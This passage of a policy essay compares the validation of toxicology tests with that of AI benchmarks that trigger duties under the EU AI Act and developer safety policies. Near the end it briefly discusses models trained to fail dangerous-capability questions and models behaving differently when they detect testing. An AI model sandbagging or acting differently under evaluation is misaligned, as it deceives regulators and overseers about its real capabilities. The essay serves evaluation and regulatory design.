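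Poor reference data are harder to avoid, because toxicologists must work out which old results to trust. Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues (2023), in *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, argue that regulators shouldn't expect new methods to be less variable than the animal tests they replace. Dropping that expectation would prevent some futile arguments over accuracy, but somebody would still have to measure how variable the animal tests are. Once experts have vetted a set of chemicals for one test, developers of later tests can reuse it and avoid most of that work and expense.

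Patents cause delay because a guideline that names one company's product can give that company a monopoly. Regulators may reasonably care about this, but it has nothing to do with whether the test works. According to ESTIV, the revised GD 34 will refer to OECD principles on making protected materials available.

Disagreement over purpose probably causes more delay than its place in the table suggests. In the 1990s the cow-cornea test failed as a full replacement for the rabbit test, and 14 years later the OECD adopted it for the narrower job of identifying severe damage. The KeratinoSens trial finished two years before the OECD described the steps in skin allergy. Regulators have to decide what they will use a test for, and that can require new science, but they can start that work before the laboratories finish.

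If a method is ready, funded and has an agreed use, the unavoidable work, a trial and its review, seems to take about two to three and a half years. It took about two years for skin corrosion and three years and five months for skin irritation. Most of the time after that went to getting many governments to accept the same text, which an agency acting alone wouldn't have to do.

None of these intervals includes the time between a guideline's adoption and its routine use. Schmeisser and colleagues note that the EU's chemicals law still specifies particular animal studies for the more complex kinds of harm. A company that submits other evidence has to show that the evidence is adequate for classifying the chemical, and risks having the regulator reject it. The animal study is therefore the safer choice for the company, even when a validated alternative covers part of the question.

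## What this record implies for AI tests that trigger obligations

New toxicity tests normally go through at least one outside laboratory before regulators rely on them. Many AI tests have had much less scrutiny, yet the EU's AI law and at least one company's safety policy already tie duties to their results. One case from toxicology seems to support the argument that AI changes too fast to wait for validation. After the 1996 endocrine law, the EPA took thirteen years to get its first validated tests ready. The rest of the toxicology record supports only part of that argument.

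### Computing power and test scores as triggers

Under the EU's AI Act, companies have extra duties, including more testing and oversight, if their general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) poses "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, training data and benchmark results.

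Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations that computers do. This is the only number in the article, which doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark.

The amount of computing used to train a model is fairly easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls it one of the relevant "approximations". In GD 34's terms, the measure is probably reliable, but its relevance is weaker, because two companies can use the same amount of computing and get quite different models if one has better training data.

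Test scores can already reduce a company's duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company over the computing threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't present one. Such a company wants a low score, much as a preservative manufacturer wants a negative result on a toxicity test.

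Anthropic has used a trigger based on capability. Its safety policy sets out AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a given capability threshold. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, notes that some of these safeguards are meant to stop models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, particularly biological ones. Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to its Claude Opus 4 model. It hadn't established that the model was over the threshold, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out.

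This changes the effect of a weak test. A weak test leads to fewer safeguards if they apply only once a test proves danger, but to more if they apply unless a test rules danger out. The second rule therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test, although the developer still decides what counts as ruling danger out. Companies can also rewrite such policies, so the 2025 case is more useful as an example of a design than as a guide to Anthropic's current rules.

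### How far AI tests are validated

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the risks they bring. That is close to what toxicologists mean by relevance. But a recital explains a law and doesn't impose duties by itself, and the Act doesn't say how strong a predictor has to be or who should check.

The best survey of current practice is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-nine experts assessed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Construct validity is a term from psychology for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

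| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16% |

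The 53% is based on a lenient standard, because an argument that the design reflected what users want could count as evidence. The last row is more worrying, because about five in six of these papers gave no statistical measure of whether a difference between two models was real. Under the Solna principles, a toxicity test should come with data on how much its results vary.

The percentages are approximate, because second reviewers of 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey covers published research benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well developers check their private tests for dangerous capabilities.

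A benchmark can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. Bean and colleagues give the example of maths questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. A toxicologist would call this a limit on the test's applicability domain.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that don't need a reference standard. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should rise and fall together across models, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Passing both would suggest that the tests measure some shared ability, but not that the ability leads to harm.

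Commonly used tests may also cover the wrong subjects. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that concern the EU. They argue that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risk.

The idea of validity in all of this work comes from psychology or from general practice in AI research. Judging AI tests by the OECD's criteria is an extrapolation from toxicology, and the criteria don't fit AI tests exactly.

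### A proposed score and its borderline cases

Three outside experts wrote a detailed proposal for a test-score trigger for the Commission's research centre. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one number. They use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which models differ most. Their example, based on more than 30 models, gives

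$$\text{score}=2.60K+3.27S+2.30M+1.98P-5.25$$

where each letter is the fraction of tasks the model got right. $K$ stands for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. $S$ is GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. $M$ is the hardest level of a maths benchmark called MATH, and $P$ is HumanEval, a programming test. For illustration, they set the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

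Suppose a model gets 72%, 45%, 52% and 90%. Its score is 1.07, so it counts as having high-impact capabilities. If it had got 42% on GPQA-diamond instead of 45%, its score would have been 0.97 and it would not have counted. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the company's legal position would depend on about six of them. If the 198 questions are a random sample of the hard questions that could be asked, a result of 45% is compatible with a true rate between 38% and 52%.

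The proposal calls for averaging three runs of this benchmark, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the effect of which questions happen to be on the test. A regulator could treat scores near the cut-off as inconclusive, as Guideline 497 does, and ask for more evidence on those models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the method still worked when they removed benchmarks or models, and they consider it robust enough for practical use. This is some evidence of what toxicologists call reliability. They deliberately left open the method's relevance, which here means whether it is a suitable way to decide which models pose a systemic risk.

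### Joint tests by governments

The closest thing AI has to a ring trial is a series of joint exercises by government testing bodies. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. They tested one model as a "proof-of-concept" to work out how several institutes could run tests jointly.

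The second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the third exercise, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). That exercise covered AI agents, which plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

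These exercises are more like prevalidation than a ring trial, because the organisers set out to develop better shared methods. A ring trial would start with a finished protocol and a fixed rule for deciding which models are over the threshold. The institutes would then test the same models, ideally without knowing which was which, and publish how often they reached the same verdict. The number of institutes is a lesser weakness, since three laboratories would be enough for many toxicology trials.

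The exercises have already exposed problems that a developer working alone might miss. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* says that in joint testing with nine other members, agents had trouble handling sensitive data even in harmless tasks. It also warns that automated and human scoring may disagree because people differ over what a task requires. Singapore and a partner then studied these problems in more detail using more realistic tasks.

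The scoring problem could make a ring trial look better than it should. If every institute used the same language model to grade answers, their scores would agree even where the model was wrong, because the institutes would share a blind spot, as the DPRA and KeratinoSens did.

A trial would also need enough models, because each model gives the laboratories one chance to disagree, as each chemical does in a toxicology trial. When laboratories agree on all $n$ items, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the true agreement rate is $n/(n+3.84)$. Perfect agreement on ten models would therefore be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and on 30 models with a rate as low as 89%. Most of the models should be near the threshold, because easy cases would make the test look more reliable than it is, as obvious irritants do in toxicology trials.

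### Does validation take too long?

The argument against requiring validation is that validation takes years and AI tests become obsolete sooner than that, so the requirement would leave obligations untriggered.

The first premise is half right. For toxicity tests that were ready, the trial and review took about two to three and a half years, and getting governments to agree usually took longer. Much of the laboratory time went on things that AI testers can avoid, such as shipping cells and waiting for rats to reach the right age.

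Repeating a software test is cheap by comparison. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run on one model and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. At those limits, three institutes could each run the six benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues propose on one model for a total of $18,000 and 54 days of work, or 18 working days per institute. Testing 30 models would raise the running cost to as much as $540,000, in the range of a toxicology validation study, but the work could still take months rather than years.

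Establishing relevance is harder to speed up, because faster computers won't help a committee decide what score on a biology test should count as dangerous. Guideline 497 took about three years even without a new ring trial, and AI regulators would have less data to start from.

Good evidence supports the second premise. The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected.

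FrontierMath therefore went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 22 months. The skin corrosion trial and its review took about two years, so a similar process started on FrontierMath's release day would have finished after the benchmark was nearly solved. Even a 13-month review of existing data, like ICCVAM's review of the mouse lymph node test, would have left only nine months to use the benchmark.

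Other benchmarks have lasted longer. HumanEval came out in 2021, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that models had saturated it by May 2025, nearly four years later. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. By that rule, FrontierMath is not yet saturated at 94%, unless some of the answers in its answer key are wrong and the highest possible score is lower. FrontierMath is also a research benchmark, not a test that triggers obligations.

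The threshold determines how quickly saturation makes a trigger useless. If a law attached duties to any model that scored 40% on FrontierMath, the best models would have crossed that line around the end of 2025, and the test would still separate them from weaker ones now. As more models passed 40%, the law would cover more companies. A test for whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon would work the same way, because the danger remains when every leading model passes.

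The EU has chosen a harder target, because under the AI Act a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The threshold has to rise when those models improve, and a test on which they all score 99% can't show which ones are in the top group. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want to update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. They thought that MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in their own basket, might be almost saturated.

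Some measures have no ceiling. Vanschoren describes one from METR, an AI evaluation group. This "time horizon" is the length of tasks an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and it had been doubling about every seven months. To keep extending the scale, somebody has to find longer tasks and time people on them.

The third premise is the weakest, because obligations go dormant only if nothing else can trigger them. In the EU, the computing threshold triggers obligations without any validated benchmark. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Even the EPA regulated 79 pesticides for their endocrine effects while it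 had no validated screening tests.

A trigger that nobody has to validate can still become outdated. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on updating the computing threshold, which many people already considered outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold in the July 2026 text is still $10^{25}$.

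Laboratory work did not delay that decision. Work on a test-based trigger may take even longer. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reports that the Commission gave priority to reviewing the computing threshold and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. A system that takes more than a year to change one number would struggle to replace a set of benchmarks every six months, validated or not. The endocrine programme also stalled after its tests were ready.

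### A worked example

Suppose that a test is useful for $L$ months after its release and takes $T$ months to validate. If the law requires validation first, the test is in force for

$$\max(0,\;L-T)$$

months. If the law allows provisional use, the test is in force for all $L$ months, and for the first $T$ of them (or all of them, if $T$ is longer than $L$) nobody knows whether it is sound. The table uses FrontierMath's 22 months and an invented test that lasts five years.

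| Time to validate | Months in force, if useful for 22 months | Months in force, if useful for 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19 (86%) | 57 (95%) |
| 12 months | 10 (45%) | 48 (80%) |
| 24 months (skin corrosion) | 0 | 36 (60%) |
| 41 months (skin irritation) | 0 | 19 (32%) |

Time in force isn't the same as benefit, because an unsound test can do harm. It may burden companies whose models are harmless, or reassure people about a model that isn't. Let $b$ be the monthly benefit of a sound test, $c$ the monthly cost of an unsound one, and $p$ the chance that the test is unsound. For each month before validation is finished, provisional use is worth

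$$(1-p)\,b-p\,c$$

compared with having no trigger at all. It is worth more than waiting if

$$p<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If a sound test would do as much good as an unsound one would do harm, a regulator should use the test provisionally when it is more likely than not to be sound. If the harm would be three times the good, the chance that the test is unsound has to be below 25%.

This condition doesn't depend on $T$ or $L$. A long validation makes the choice more important but doesn't change which choice is right. "Validation would take too long" is therefore an incomplete argument for acting early, because it omits how likely the test is to be wrong.

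An existing trigger changes the sum. Suppose that the computing threshold already delivers a fraction $f$ of the benefit of a sound test, and that the new test would replace it. Provisional use is then better only if

$$p<(1-f)\,\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If costs and benefits are equal and $f=0.6$, the chance that the test is unsound has to be below 20%. The better the existing trigger is, the stronger the case for checking a test before it replaces that trigger.

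A quick check can lower $p$ a good deal. The six-chemical check in the MCF-7 example would have flagged the bad test about 70% of the time and a good one about 11% of the time. If a similar check on an AI test had the same error rates, and the test started with a 40% chance of being unsound, passing would lower that chance to

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.3}{0.4\times 0.3+0.6\times 0.89}\approx 0.18$$

This is just under the 20% limit, and the study might take a few weeks. The borrowed error rates are only a guide, and checking whether laboratories agree wouldn't reveal that a test consistently measures the wrong thing.

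Regulators can also validate the next version while the current one is in force. Performance standards cut the runs needed to validate a new skin corrosion product to a fifth of the number in the original trial. If the same reduction applied to a two-year validation, a new set of questions would take about five months to validate. With a new version every six months, each would come into force at five months old and be replaced at 11 months, within a 22-month life. Only the first version would need the full two years. This works only if the versions are similar enough to share evidence, which can't be assumed, given the gap in accuracy between EPISKIN and EpiDerm.

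### Why models are harder to test than chemicals

A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but a model's performance depends partly on how the testers ask the questions, how many attempts they allow and which tools they provide. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore specify the settings for each benchmark. For agents, they ask for at least tools to run commands, run Python code and edit files.

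They also propose a rule with no real equivalent in toxicology. If the regulator gets much better performance from a model than the company did with the same methods, the regulator's result counts. This makes sense because completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, while failing may only reflect poor instructions. When two laboratories disagree about a capability, the higher score is usually the better guide, unless the scoring was faulty or the model had already seen the answers.

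A model's training data often contains the answers to test questions, since developers use huge amounts of text that may include published benchmarks. That makes the model look more capable than it is, and could trigger obligations that its real capabilities don't warrant. The usual remedy is to keep the questions hidden. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests that Vanschoren describes, uses both public and private questions. But hidden questions conflict with the Solna principle that all supporting data be open to review, and companies can't use them to assess their own models. A sensible compromise would be to show the questions to independent reviewers under a duty of confidentiality, and publish them once they are no longer in use.

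Companies may also want their models to score badly. They could train a model to fail particular questions, or make little effort to bring out its abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest banning training on the test questions, backed by statistical checks and whistleblowers. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. That is plausible for maths and programming, but much less so for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because a low score there is good publicity.

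An AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of testing. A ring trial might not reveal this, because every laboratory would see the same test behaviour and agree on the result. Testers would need other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

New models can also fall outside the range of models used to validate the test. A benchmark that worked for models that answer immediately may not work for agents that use tools for hours. Toxicologists have the same problem with unfamiliar chemicals, but most chemicals on the market aren't usually replaced within two years, as AI models can be.

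The hardest problem is the lack of a reference standard. The rabbit eye test often gave inconsistent results, but developers could at least compare new methods with it. Nobody has a list of 60 AI models with known rates of causing mass casualties, and nobody should try to create one. The best substitutes are indirect. Vanschoren points to red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm, and to "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. An uplift study could serve as a reference for a cheap set of questions, if models that score higher on the questions also give people more help. The study would be slow and expensive, and for the worst harms it could use only safe stand-ins for the real task.

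### Three ways to phase validation in

A law could require full validation before a score triggers anything. This gives companies the most certainty and makes the trigger hardest to attack in court. Congress chose this approach for endocrine screening. It makes sense when the duty is severe and hard to reverse, or when another trigger applies in the meantime. Without a second trigger, it rewards anyone who can prolong the argument over whether the evidence is good enough.

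Provisional triggers avoid the gap but can easily become permanent, much as the Draize test became the standard without ever being validated. A fixed review date would help, but only if missing it has consequences, and missing the dates in the EPA's 2001 settlement had almost none.

If the trigger lapses when the review is late, companies gain from delay, but if it continues unchanged, the regulator has no reason to hurry. The rules could instead keep the trigger in force but let companies respond to it with other evidence once the review is overdue. This would put pressure on the regulator without leaving a period when no trigger applies.

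The remaining option is to match the evidence to the duty, as the OECD does when it asks for less assurance from a screening test than from a replacement test. Vanschoren proposes something similar for AI, mainly to save money. All models would take cheap capability tests, and only those that crossed a threshold, raised certain red flags or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to expensive safety tests. Extending the OECD's approach to AI duties might give a scale like this:

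| What a positive result triggers | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| The company sends the regulator more information | A public protocol and repeat runs by the test's developer |
| The company pays for more thorough tests | A small study in a second laboratory, with some borderline models |
| The company adds safeguards before release | Agreement between three laboratories, hidden questions and some evidence linking scores to harm |
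| The regulator restricts or bans the model | Independent review of all the evidence, including results from other kinds of test |

Requiring a model to fail two tests in sequence reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models than either test alone. Suppose a cheap first test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, while a thorough second test catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of harmless models will fail both tests, but only 81% of dangerous ones will. The first test should therefore have a low threshold for flagging models, even if it sends many harmless ones to the second.

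Matching evidence to duties looks like the best of the three for most AI triggers, and it can include provisional use in the lower rows. It is weakest in the third row, where the duty is costly and evidence linking scores to harm is scarcest. For those duties, a regulator could follow the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2025 decision and require safeguards unless the company's tests rule the danger out. The company would then have to keep the safeguards in place if the evidence was weak, so it would have good reason to help pay for the validation study.
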